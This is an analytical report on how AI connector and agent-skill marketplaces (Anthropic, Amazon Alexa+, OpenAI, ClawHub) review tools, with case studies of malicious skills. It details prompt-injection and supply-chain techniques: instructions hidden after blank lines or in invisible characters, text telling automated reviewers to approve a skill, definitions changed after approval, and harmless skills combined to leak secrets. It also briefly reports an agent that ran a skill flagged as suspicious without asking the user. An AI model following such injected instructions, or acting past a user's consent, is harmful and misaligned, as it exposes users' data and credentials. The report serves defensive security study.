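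OpenAI could vary its checks on changes to a definition according to the risk. It already removes deleted tools without checks, since a plugin with fewer tools can do less harm. It could accept definitions that ask for less data almost as quickly, and reserve human review for new tools that spend money, send messages or delete files. The existing labels would identify many of these tools, though OpenAI would still need to check for developers who label them falsely to avoid human review.

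## Anthropic's connector directory and Amazon's Alexa+ add-ons

Anthropic and Amazon both list tools that run on developers' own servers. Anthropic lets developers change a listed tool at any time and warns users that this can happen, while Amazon stores a copy of each tool's definition and tells developers to submit updates for certification. Under both systems, developers can still replace the code that runs when a tool is called.

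### How a connector gets its label

A connector is an MCP server that a user links to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. According to Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors* (2026), the directory had more than 300 third-party connectors in June 2026, and millions of people used them every day.

Anthropic previously promised developers "One review process for everyone" and ruled out any preferred-connector designation. It now labels each listed connector either Community or Verified. If a user adds a server by typing in its address, Claude labels it Custom, which means Anthropic hasn't reviewed it.

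The developer of the hotel search needs a paid Claude plan to list it. The developer connects the server to Anthropic's portal, which reads the tool definitions and flags any that lack the required labels. The developer then describes the product, states who owns the service behind it, confirms that they have run every tool, and accepts seven policy statements about issues such as prompt injection and the collection of conversation data. Anthropic scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it as a Community connector.

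People review only some submissions. Anthropic may send a connector to Verified review if it looks highly useful to Claude users, and reviewers then test whether each of its tools works. Anthropic uses software to select connectors for this review, and developers cannot apply. A Community label may therefore mean only that Anthropic has not put the connector through Verified review.

When usefulness determines which connectors are reviewed, reviewers focus on those that many people are likely to use and can miss dangerous ones. A little-used connector that can delete a company's files might stay at Community level while reviewers test every tool in a popular weather service.

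The automatic scan probably reveals little about what a tool does behind a login. Anthropic's policy requires developers to provide a test account, but reviewers ask for access only when a connector goes to Verified review.

### What Anthropic checks

The same criteria apply to both labels. Like OpenAI, Anthropic requires tool descriptions to match what the tools do and forbids them to promote products or interfere with other tools. It also rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions or direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. Without that rule, a harmless description could pass review while pointing to a web page that the developer later rewrites. Reviewers can enforce the rule by reading the descriptions, but a server can also put instructions in its replies, which may differ on every call.

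A developer may not combine reading and writing in one tool, such as one that can either fetch or delete a booking, even if the description explains both. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time but always asks before running a destructive one, so neither label would suit a tool that did both.

Unless it agrees otherwise in writing, Anthropic excludes software that carries out financial transactions, generates images or video as its main service, or includes advertising or paid placements, however well the software works. Anthropic could list the hotel search, but a tool that charged the user's card for a room would probably not qualify. Excluding payment tools limits the damage a listed connector can do, unless the developer adds one after listing. Ranking hotels by commission would arguably break the rule on paid placements, but a reviewer would have trouble spotting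 it.

Anthropic asks for less proof of identity than OpenAI does. Developers must own or control the web domains their connectors use, but Anthropic does not make them prove this by publishing a code on the domain. Unless a person reviews the connector, Anthropic seems to rely largely on the developer's word.

### What the labels change

A Verified connector has a checkmark beside its name. A Community connector has a text label, and before users connect it, Claude reminds them that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth.

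The labels also affect a few features. Only Verified connectors can embed other websites in their interactive screens or use a different server address for each customer. Otherwise, Community and Verified connectors work the same way. A Community connector linked to a user's email account can read as much of it as a Verified one with the same permissions.

Anthropic tells developers that Claude can also suggest any listed connector that seems relevant during a conversation. Users may therefore first hear of a Community connector from Claude and take the suggestion as a sign of approval.

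### Changes after listing

Anthropic warns users that a connector's developer decides what tools it offers and may change them at any time. In July 2026, Anthropic told developers in *Manage your listing after publishing* that an MCP server was "a live API", with "no scheduled re-review", and that Claude would pick up new tools the next time it connected. Anthropic has since removed the statement about re-review but still lets developers change tools without resubmitting them.

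Suppose the hotel developer adds the sentence telling the model to put the traveller's name and home address in the city field. Claude would receive the new description the next time it connects, and Anthropic's published process doesn't require anyone to check it first. Claude might decline to follow the instruction, but that would depend on its training, not the review. The developer could also add a tool and falsely label it read-only, which might let it run without the user's confirmation.

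Anthropic is stricter about the listing. A human reviewer must approve any change to the tagline, icon, description or tool names shown on the page. The text that users read when choosing a connector is therefore reviewed, but the text Claude relies on to use it can change without review. The listed tools may also differ from those the server now offers.

Anthropic accepts agent skills in bundles of files called plugins, and it scans every new version as it scanned the first. If a version fails, the directory keeps serving the last one that passed. Anthropic could scan tool definitions in much the same way, since Claude receives them when it connects to a connector's server.

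If a provider moves its server and updates the listing, people who had already connected keep using the old address, and Claude labels their connector Custom. This happens even when only the last part of the address has changed. However, replacing every tool at the same address does not change the label.

Anthropic measures each listed server's errors, speed and use, and sends some monitoring traffic of its own. This should reveal servers that have stopped working, whereas Amazon often left broken skills in its store. The monitoring would not show that a hotel search tool was copying travellers' dates to a data broker.

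Under its directory terms, Anthropic may test a connector at any time but is "not obligated to monitor" it. Anthropic may also remove a connector for any reason, including user complaints, security concerns and changes in its policy. Removal makes a connector harder to find, but anyone with the address can still add it as a Custom connector.

### Whether the checkmark is a certificate

A statement about one day's review can be a certificate even if it comes with no guarantee about the future. The Verified label fits the definition of a certificate well because it means that reviewers tested the tools and the connector met the directory policy at the time. The Community label is closer to a developer's declaration, which Anthropic has screened with software.

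Anthropic's checkmark is a poor way to show what reviewers tested because it appears beside a connector's name with no version or date. The name stays the same when the tools change, so the checkmark can appear beside tools that no reviewer has seen. A Common Criteria certificate lists the version it covers, so a buyer can compare it with the product. Claude's reminder about limited review appears only for Community connectors, though Verified developers can change their tools just as freely.

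Anthropic has also narrowed its description of the Verified mark. In June 2026, it stated in *Connector verification* that it had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". A July version of its *Connectors directory* still included security. Anthropic now says that it tests these connectors for quality and compatibility, and that verification "isn't a security audit". It may have changed the review or only described it more accurately. Anyone still relying on the June description would expect too much of the mark.

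The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged a similar gap between a seal and the checks behind it at TRUSTe, an American company that awarded privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe told the public that it recertified seal holders every year, but according to the FTC it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. The FTC (2015) approved a final order that forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), which quotes the regulator's view that "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers".

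Anthropic promises less than TRUSTe did. It says publicly that it conducts "ongoing reviews" of listed software but sets no schedule for them. Even so, a checkmark can persuade people who never read the explanation behind it. Users can reasonably infer from it that someone at Anthropic once ran each of the connector's tools and found that it worked, but not that the tools are still the same or that the developer handles their data well. Anthropic could make this clearer by showing the review date and whether the tool definitions have changed since.

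### From development to the Alexa+ Store

Amazon announced in July 2026 that companies could connect MCP servers to Alexa+. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), the travel company Priceline plans to let customers find and book hotels by talking to the assistant and pay with a card saved in their Amazon account. Amazon thus invites the kind of transaction that Anthropic excludes by default.

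The developer links the server to Alexa+ by creating an add-on, a package that holds the store listing and settings. Amazon supplies a program that connects to the server, reads its tools and drafts much of the package. It also generates tests from the service's description, and the developer can add to these tests. The developer then tries the add-on in a simulator and on real devices.

Amazon's *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons* divides the life of an add-on into four stages:

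1. Development: the developer can change anything.
2. In review: the developer can withdraw the add-on but not edit it. If it fails, Amazon returns it to development with a report of the faults.
3. Certified: the add-on has passed, and the developer chooses when to publish it.
4. Live: customers can use it.

Customers can enable add-ons in the Alexa+ Store, but the assistant may also suggest one that fits a request. A customer could therefore start using an add-on without seeing its store page.

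Amazon says it will suppress a live add-on that falls below its standards. A soft suppression moves the add-on back to the certified stage, where the developer cannot change it. A hard suppression sends it back to development, and it must be certified again before it can return. The developer can also restore an earlier version.

### What Amazon requires

Under Amazon's *Functional Requirements*, every tool that a server lists must work, and its description must not overstate what the tool does. An add-on must also work by voice alone on devices without a screen, so a hotel search may read out no more than five options at a time. Before a payment, the add-on must state the full price, including taxes and fees, and get the customer's explicit agreement. It must then charge that amount and send a receipt. A tester can check all of this by making a booking.

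Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* state that customers should finish the task without going to another website or app. This is convenient, but it makes the price confirmation more important because the customer may never see the hotel company's checkout page.

Amazon's *Policy Requirements* cover personal data in more detail. Amazon rejects an add-on if its tools have input fields unrelated to its purpose, or if it sends personal data beyond what the customer has permitted. Every add-on must have a privacy policy and tell customers, before they first use it, what data it will share. Shopping add-ons need a four-digit voice code and written confirmation for purchases over $100. A reviewer can find an unnecessary passport field by reading the tool definition, but the definition doesn't show where the server sends a passport number after receiving it.

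Amazon explicitly requires protection against prompt injection only from social add-ons and those with user-written content. A hotel search add-on that repeats guests' comments carries the same risk, but Amazon does not make clear whether the rule would cover it.

### What stays fixed after certification

Amazon tells developers that "Alexa+ refreshes tool information only on deployment". The hotel developer's request for a home address could reach Claude users as soon as it appeared on the server, but it would not reach Alexa+ customers until at least the next deployment. Amazon's *Build Alexa+ Add-ons* directs developers to test each update and submit it for certification. Other Amazon guides mention only redeployment, so it is not entirely clear whether every changed definition must wait for a review. A review is probably required, because deployment puts an add-on in the development stage.

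At runtime, Amazon sends each request through the add-on to the developer's MCP server. The developer can, for example, start ranking hotels by commission without deploying a new version of the add-on, just as a skill developer could replace a skill's back end. Restoring an earlier version of the add-on would bring back the old tool definitions but not the old server code.

The stored tool definitions may not limit what a server can ask for. MCP lets a server request more information while it handles a call, a feature called elicitation. According to Amazon, Alexa+ first tries to answer from context and asks the customer if it needs more. The server writes these requests as it runs, so they are not in the stored definitions. A hotel search certified with fields for a city and dates might therefore start asking for a home address. With the old Alexa, the back end could ask the same question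 but was unlikely to receive the answer without a suitable slot. Amazon's policy forbids collecting unnecessary data, and the company may filter these requests, but its guide does not describe a filter.

The old Alexa read a skill's reply aloud, whereas Alexa+ uses a language model to interpret the reply and decide what to do next. A hostile sentence in a hotel's listing could therefore influence the assistant's actions as well as its words.

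### The old and new Alexa rules compared

Amazon had always required certification for changes to a skill's configuration, even a new logo (Zara, *Performing Your Live Skill Update*, 2021). It offered faster, automated certification for new slot values, such as the latest film titles (Amazon, *Update Live Skills in Minutes*, 2020). The new rules keep the general approach but are stricter on several points.

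| | Alexa skills | Alexa+ add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of what the product accepts | Frozen; changes needed certification | Stored at deployment; updates go through certification |
| Back-end code | Developer could change it at any time | The same |
| Needless requests for data | Forbidden, but researchers got suspicious slots approved | Unrelated input fields are grounds for rejection |
| Privacy policy | Not required if the developer declared no data collection | Required for every add-on |
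| Products for children | Allowed, later only from approved developers | Forbidden |
| Copies | Researchers published several identical skills | Duplicates and near-duplicates are grounds for rejection |
| Use of another company's name | Researchers published skills as "Microsoft" and "Samsung" | Developer must have proof of the right to use the brand |
| Withdrawal | A hidden skill still worked for existing users | Suppression moves the add-on out of the live stage |

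The rule on input fields addresses one of the weaknesses that Cheng and colleagues exploited, with a children's skill whose slot accepted surnames and streets. It would give a reviewer who noticed such a field a clear reason to reject it. The rule does less about the problem Le and colleagues identified, in which a product needs a field for an honest purpose but its developer later misuses the data. For example, a booking tool has to take the guest's name, and its developer can sell the name afterwards.

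The ban on products for children removes the category in which Amazon's review had its most embarrassing failures. It also requires less judgement from reviewers, who no longer have to decide whether a story may ask for a child's name. A ban on copies is also easy to apply if Amazon compares submissions, which it did not appear to do with skills.

Neither the old nor the new rules deal with a back end that complies only during review. Amazon's threat to suppress substandard add-ons would help only if Amazon kept testing them in ways their servers couldn't recognise as tests. It has not published how often it will run such tests.

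### Rules on paper and a closed preview

The Alexa+ programme is in private preview, and developers must request access. Amazon still limits the tools to "select partners working directly with our team", according to *Build for Alexa+*. Amazon calls its evaluation criteria preliminary and plans to issue final ones before general release. Several of the first companies, including Priceline, were not due to start building with MCP until the second half of 2026.

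The restriction probably protects customers more than any single certification rule does. Amazon knows who its partners are, and a company such as Priceline has a reputation and a business relationship to lose. A preview without scandals would therefore be weak evidence of how well Amazon's reviewers would handle thousands of unfamiliar developers.

Amazon's record with skills is a reason not to judge its new system by the written rules. Amazon prohibited children's skills from collecting any personal information, yet it certified all seven test skills that did so. No comparable experiment appears to have been published on Alexa+ add-ons or Anthropic's labels. Researchers could attempt one with Anthropic's directory now, since anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a connector. They would need Amazon to accept them as partners before they could test Alexa+.

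## Open marketplaces for agent skills

Almost anyone can publish in an open marketplace for agent skills, and the marketplace relies on software scanners to find malicious skills. An agent skill is a folder of files, so scanners can read all of it, whereas Amazon's reviewers could not read Alexa skills in full. But the files are mostly instructions in ordinary language, and scanners often disagree about which instructions are dangerous.

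### ClawHub and the ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. People use it as a personal assistant, often with access to their email, calendar and messages, and can add skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. On 2 February, *From Automation to Infection* (VirusTotal, 2026) reported that VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days.

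At about the same time, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of these to what appears to be a single campaign, which the company named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

A typical ClawHavoc skill posed as a useful tool, such as a YouTube video summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. Its documentation listed another program to install first, under the heading "Prerequisites". Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, and Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal. The Mac version installed a commercially sold program that steals passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

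The malware was not in the skill's folder, so an antivirus scan of the folder would have found no infected file. The password on the Windows archive also prevented scanners from looking inside it. Another 29 skills had names close to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it.

The six malicious skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market and, about 180 lines in, a back door that opened whenever someone ran a search. A reviewer who looked only at the installation steps would have missed it. A fake weather skill sent the agent's private configuration file to an outside address.

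Counts of the skills in the campaign differ. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 1,184 and states that these skills got in despite ClawHub's official vetting tools. The first wave cannot have got past the current tools because, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub added VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, only after the February reports.

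### What ClawHub checks now

OpenClaw announced on 7 February that VirusTotal would scan every skill published to ClawHub, according to *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* by the security vendor Penligent. ClawHub packages each skill and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the files change. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's records and uploads the package for analysis if it finds no match. ClawHub can then approve the skill automatically, attach a warning or block it. Penligent adds that ClawHub rescans active skills every day. These scans can catch threats that VirusTotal previously missed, but they may not detect changes to web pages that a skill links to.

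By the end of May, ClawHub was using more scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes the process from the inside. Several of them work for OpenClaw or for Nvidia, which supplies one of the tools. VirusTotal looks for known malware. A second program searches the files for risky patterns, such as commands that read passwords. Nvidia's SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would lead an agent to do. ClawScan uses these results and information about the skill's origin to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a language model, made 99.6% of these decisions. ClawHub had proposed signing approved skills but had not yet begun.

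Unit 42 still found five malicious skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts. These are only the skills that Unit 42 identified, so they don't show how many ClawHub missed in total.

### Why harmful instructions are hard to spot

Most malicious skills contain no malicious code. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) classed 6,637 of 35,878 skills submitted to the service as malicious, and in 62% of those the harm lay entirely in plain-language instructions. Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a smaller set of malicious skills, with 84% of the vulnerabilities in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in scripts. Only a tenth of the skills on ClawHub include any code files, so antivirus programs have little to examine.

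A hotel-search skill might include instructions to check the traveller's calendar for free dates, compare prices on three websites, and send the traveller's saved login details to a "rate-matching service". The third instruction is an attack, but it has the same form as the other two, and the agent has the same reason to follow it.

The usual defences against prompt injection do not help much with agent skills, as *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) explains. These defences separate trusted instructions from untrusted data and treat a command in the data, such as an order to forward emails in a hotel review, as a sign of attack. But a skill consists of instructions, so a harmful one has the same authority as the legitimate ones around it. When Etteib and colleagues tested an existing prompt-injection detector on skills, it did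 little better than chance.

A skill's wording may not show whether an instruction is harmful. One malicious skill offered to prepare software for release by packing up a project's configuration files and uploading them to "team shared storage". It took every password and key file in the project. A company might want a tool that did this with its own storage, so a reviewer would have to know who controlled the destination.

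VirusTotal found that attackers had hidden instructions in 90 of the 6,637 skills. In 56, the instructions came after a long run of blank lines, where a reader would probably have stopped scrolling. Another 28 used comments that web pages don't display but agents read, and six used invisible characters. One skill that looked up health statistics had 733 blank lines followed by an order to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. The user would have received a false answer, though nothing in the skill would have stolen a password or damaged a computer.

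Software can easily undo these tricks by reading the raw file and removing invisible characters and extra blank lines, but judging instructions that anyone can see is harder.

### Three ways to examine a skill

Pattern matching takes the least computation of the review methods. A program searches for known signs of attack, such as a command that downloads and runs a file. It gives the same result every time, but it misses harmful requests that are worded in unfamiliar ways and flags harmless tools that use the same commands.

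A language model can read the whole folder and assess what it would lead an agent to do. This catches more attacks written in plain language, but the model still judges only the text. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes a judge that never runs the skill. Prompt injection can also mislead a model used as a reviewer. One skill in VirusTotal's collection contained text telling automated reviewers that an audit had found the skill safe and that they should approve it.

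Trial execution means running the skill in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and recording what happens. Liu and colleagues used all three methods in sequence. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, neither of them ClawHub. They narrowed these to 4,287 candidates by pattern matching, with a language model to help with the written instructions. They then ran each candidate several times in a sandbox containing fake passwords and keys, with a limit of 60 seconds. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 candidates that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157.

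A positive result from this process is strong evidence that a skill is malicious, since 99.6% of its alarms were correct on a separate set of 300 labelled skills. Failing to confirm an attack is much weaker evidence that a skill is safe. The team rechecked 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 93% contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60 seconds. Another 2% were real attacks that needed more than one session. If that 2% holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the sandbox missed about 80 attacks, half as many as it caught, not counting any harm behind the dormant triggers. Google's Bouncer had the same weakness with phone apps.

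Hossain and colleagues compared scanners on 100 skills from ClawHub, of which they classed 78 as malicious and 22 as harmless. The totals below add up their results for each type of threat. Some methods have no results for nine of the malicious skills.

| Method | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 15 of 78 | 2 of 22 |
| ClawScan | 29 of 78 | 1 of 22 |
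| ClawVet (pattern rules) | 20 of 69 | 1 of 22 |
| Language model, no examples given | 46 of 69 | 3 of 22 |
| Language model, some examples given | 52 of 69 | 2 of 22 |
| SkillSieve (several language-model checks) | 56 of 69 | 1 of 22 |
| The team's own language-model judge | 78 of 78 | 0 of 22 |

VirusTotal and ClawScan did worst when the attack was in the instructions. Of 19 skills vulnerable to prompt injection, VirusTotal flagged none and ClawScan flagged three. The paper treats ClawScan as a signature scanner, but Koc and colleagues describe it as using a language model, so the paper's results may be for an older version.

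The perfect score of the team's own judge deserves some caution. The team also built the test set, and its idea of a malicious skill seems broad. One of its main examples, a tool for a Chinese social network, stored what users typed without checking it. That is a weakness an attacker could exploit, but it may be an honest developer's mistake, and a malware scanner could reasonably let it pass. Sandbox runs gave the team enough evidence to call only six of the 78 skills malicious, and it left the rest as suspicious. (It ran only skills that VirusTotal or ClawScan had also flagged.)

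The team also tried four open models as the judge, and the share of skills they flagged ranged from 35% to 95%. The model that flagged the most was not necessarily the most accurate. These results suggest that a scanner's accuracy depends on its model, but they are less useful for judging ClawHub's scanner, which uses a much stronger model than any of the four.

Trial execution also depends on a model, because written instructions do nothing until an agent follows them. The team ran most of its tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. A newer agent might refuse an instruction that GPT-3.5-turbo followed, or complete an attack that was too complicated for the older model.

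A warning on a marketplace page does little good if the agent that installs the skill never receives it. In one trial, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet used a skill described as an update checker. VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had both marked the skill as suspicious, but the agent went ahead without asking the user. The agent tried to install an unrelated trading program and failed only because it lacked administrator rights.

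### A cheaper detector and its error rates

Having a capable language model read every skill in full costs money, and the cost grows with the marketplace. Etteib and colleagues tried to reduce this cost by having the model read only the parts of a skill that an agent was most likely to follow. Their program splits a skill into sections, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A very small language model reads the whole skill, and the program measures how much attention the model gives each section. (Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each word influences the model's processing of the others.) A larger model then judges the five sections that received the most attention.

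The method assumes that an injected instruction must attract the model's attention to work. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the harmful section was among the ten that attracted the most attention in 95% of them, but the larger model often failed to flag it. The full system caught 11 of the 21 when it judged five sections per skill and 12 when it judged ten, with no false alarms among 120 harmless skills.

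The team then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, including ClawHub, for about $34. Reading them all in full would have cost about $76. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills that either their detector or the same judge reading whole files had flagged:

- 131 were malicious, and 82 of these disguised their purpose.
- 80 were tools for attacking or testing computer systems, which security researchers also use.
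- 27 were false alarms.
- 121 remained in dispute.

The paper reports a precision (the share of alarms that were right) of 83%, or 131 out of 158, but this excludes both the disputed skills and the security tools. The reviewers agreed that 36% of all 359 flagged skills were malicious. The true figure depends on the disputed cases, a third of the alarms, which two trained reviewers could not settle even with the complete files. Several of the false alarms were skills that warned users about malware, because these mention passwords and attacks as often as real malware does.

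The detector found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the judge that read whole files found 81. The judge apparently misses a single malicious line more easily in a long file of ordinary documentation. The 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods caught, so neither figure gives a true detection rate. The laboratory detection rate of just over half is a better guide to what the detector misses, though it comes from only 21 skills.

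### When most alarms are false

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary more than a hundredfold.

| Source | Skills examined | Called malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues, two other registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub in May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| Etteib and colleagues, three marketplaces | 134,934 | 131 | 0.1% |
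| VirusTotal, skills submitted to it | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from what each group examined and how much proof it required. Koi audited ClawHub during an attack, while Koc and colleagues audited it after months of scanning and removals. People may send a skill to VirusTotal because they already suspect it. Liu and colleagues counted only skills whose harmful behaviour they had confirmed. One prolific attacker can also change the total. A single actor was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed and nearly all of those in Koi's first count.

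Malicious skills are therefore probably rare in most of a marketplace, which makes even a good scanner's alarms unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills (a recall of 90%) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
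| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, if a share *b* of skills are malicious and the scanner has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If only 0.2% of the skills were malicious, closer to what Liu and colleagues found, about 3% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. If 1% were malicious, the scanner would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a hundred harmless skills for half of its alarms to be correct.

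A small benchmark cannot show that a scanner is that accurate. Hossain and colleagues built a judge that flagged none of 22 harmless skills, but its false-alarm rate could still be nearly 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example marketplace, that rate would put more than 1,200 honest developers under suspicion.

The marketplace could run a second scanner on the 585 flagged skills. If that scanner had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would flag 81 of the malicious skills and about 25 of the harmless ones. About three-quarters of the skills still flagged would be malicious, but the marketplace would miss 19 malicious skills instead of 10.

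Scanners often disagree because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues found that all three of ClawHub's scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases out of 67,453. Just one scanner was responsible for 82% of the skills that any of them flagged. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan finally called malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14, though SkillSpector had flagged three-quarters of those that ClawScan called suspicious. If ClawHub blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would let most of the malware through, but blocking every skill that any of them flagged would remove thousands of useful ones. People had confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but the published dataset leaves out their judgements, so it can't be used to determine which scanner was right.

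ClawHub can avoid the choice by attaching a warning, but it had labelled 25,504 skills, or 38% of the total, as suspicious. SkillSpector's warnings often mean that a skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong, not that its author intends harm. A skill that manages someone's email deserves such a warning even if its author is honest. But users who see warnings on more than a third of skills will probably learn to ignore them.

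### Harmless skills that combine badly

All these scanners examine one skill at a time, but an agent may use several in the same task. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, give the example of a skill that loads a project's settings, including its secret keys, and another that sends whatever it receives to a web address. Each is an ordinary tool, but an agent with both could read the keys and send them to a stranger.

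From 4,000 public skills, the team chose 560 pairs whose combined abilities would allow one of eight kinds of attack. On average, about 98% of the skills passed each of three scanners. The team then ran the unmodified pairs in a sandbox. Given prompts that hinted at how the two skills might connect, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the attack in 27.9% of trials, and one using GPT-4o-mini did so in 9.7%.

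Those results describe what an attacker could achieve by choosing both the skills and the wording of the request. When the team used prompts that described only a harmless task, the chosen pairs still caused harm in 17.0% of trials, compared with 3.1% for pairs picked at random. The random pairs are closer to an ordinary user's situation, though few everyday tasks would call for two unrelated skills at once.

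An attacker could also design skills to work together. The team used software to revise the instructions of both skills while keeping each acceptable to one of the scanners. With the revised skills and the hinting prompts, the agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the harm in 73.8% of trials. More than 90% of the revised skills still passed each scanner.

Zhou and colleagues explain the problem by counting the sequences of actions available to an agent. If a skill has two abilities, the agent can use either one alone or both in either order, which makes four sequences. Two such skills allow eight sequences when used separately. Used together, they allow 64, of which 56 combine abilities from both skills. If all 64 are safe, each skill must be safe by itself, but skills that are safe by themselves may still be unsafe together.

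A marketplace therefore cannot certify a combination of skills by certifying each skill, and it cannot test every combination. The 67,453 skills in the ClawHub dataset form about 2.3 billion pairs, before counting groups of three or more. The agent's own application has far fewer combinations to check, since a user with 20 skills has 190 pairs and adding another skill creates 20 more. If the marketplace recorded what each skill can do, such as read secrets or send data out, the application could warn the user before a new skill completed a dangerous combination, or limit what the skills could do together.

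## Tools that turned harmful after approval

A marketplace scanner checks a skill as it is on the day of the scan. In three documented cases, people began relying on an AI tool that was harmless at first and later became harmful. The security firm AIR made its own skill, brand-landingpage, harmful as an experiment. An attacker did the same with a family of cloned skills in July 2026, and a developer did so with an email package called postmark-mcp in September 2025. None of these tools went through certification like Amazon's or Apple's. Their approval consisted of a maintainer's consent, a clean scan, a place in a registry or just a few harmless versions.

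### A skill that pointed to the wrong website

AIR's skill offered to interview users about their brand and then build them a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a collection of skills on GitHub, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days, according to The Hacker News (2026). The collection had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and the skill now appeared to have them too. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

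The borrowed popularity probably helped a great deal. The skill's page in a public registry, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 39,900 installs. A skill with the same text in a repository with two stars has 64 installs (skills.sh, 2026). Some of the difference must be due to the advertisement.

To use Stitch, an agent needs a software kit from Google. The skill instructed the agent to follow the installation steps in an online manual for the kit. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that an honest author would have written much the same thing. Only the manual's address was wrong, because it looked like Google's but belonged to AIR.

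At first the address led to the genuine Stitch manual. AIR ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and Nvidia and those built into skills.sh. All of them passed it because they examined only the submitted files. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the manual with a page that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. A criminal could have used the same method to read files or steal passwords.

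AIR counted the messages its script sent back and reported that it had reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed that number. The skills.sh counter makes it plausible, but it counts installs, and one person can install a skill several times and never use it. AIR also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security products and was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* cites the experiment in explaining why the firm invested.

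Hoppe checked AIR's account against the public record in September 2026. The skill's file contained no malicious code, but it pointed to the look-alike address and was still in the GitHub collection three months after AIR published its report on 22 June. These findings support AIR's description of the method but not its figure for the number of agents. Whoever controls the address could change the page again.

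The harmful page was probably up for no more than seven weeks before AIR revealed it, because skills.sh first recorded the skill on 2 May. No maintainer, scanner or user is known to have detected the change before AIR disclosed it. The people who answered the advertisement did not know they were part of a test. Cheng and colleagues had been more careful with their Alexa skills, removing each violation before the public could hear it.

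One scanner had flagged the relevant risk in a very similar skill. According to ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026), the marketplace's scanner labelled a Stitch skill suspicious on 19 April, partly because it could install software from an unspecified source. The scan result included advice to check where the software came from before installing it. Implexa's *brand-landingpage*, a copy of that listing, shows that the skill's file had the same name as AIR's, though nothing else links it to the company. Another registry, Tessl, checked the structure and format of AIR's own skill and passed it on all 16 points.

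### Cloned skills on skills.sh

In August 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, reported a real attack. According to its *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, someone using the name karli-paperclip copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and the skills that come with it into a GitHub organisation with a similar name.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registered a look-alike web domain and copied the Paperclip code |
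| 5 July | skills.sh first recorded installs of the copied skills, which were identical to the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the copy of Paperclip but left the skills alone |
| 11 July | The attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills |
| 30 July | The attacker made the malicious code run automatically when someone installed the copy of Paperclip |
| 1–2 August | Zenity found the skills and reported them, and the companies that host skills.sh and GitHub removed them |

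An agent that followed the new guide would download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts and databases, and sent what it found to the attacker.

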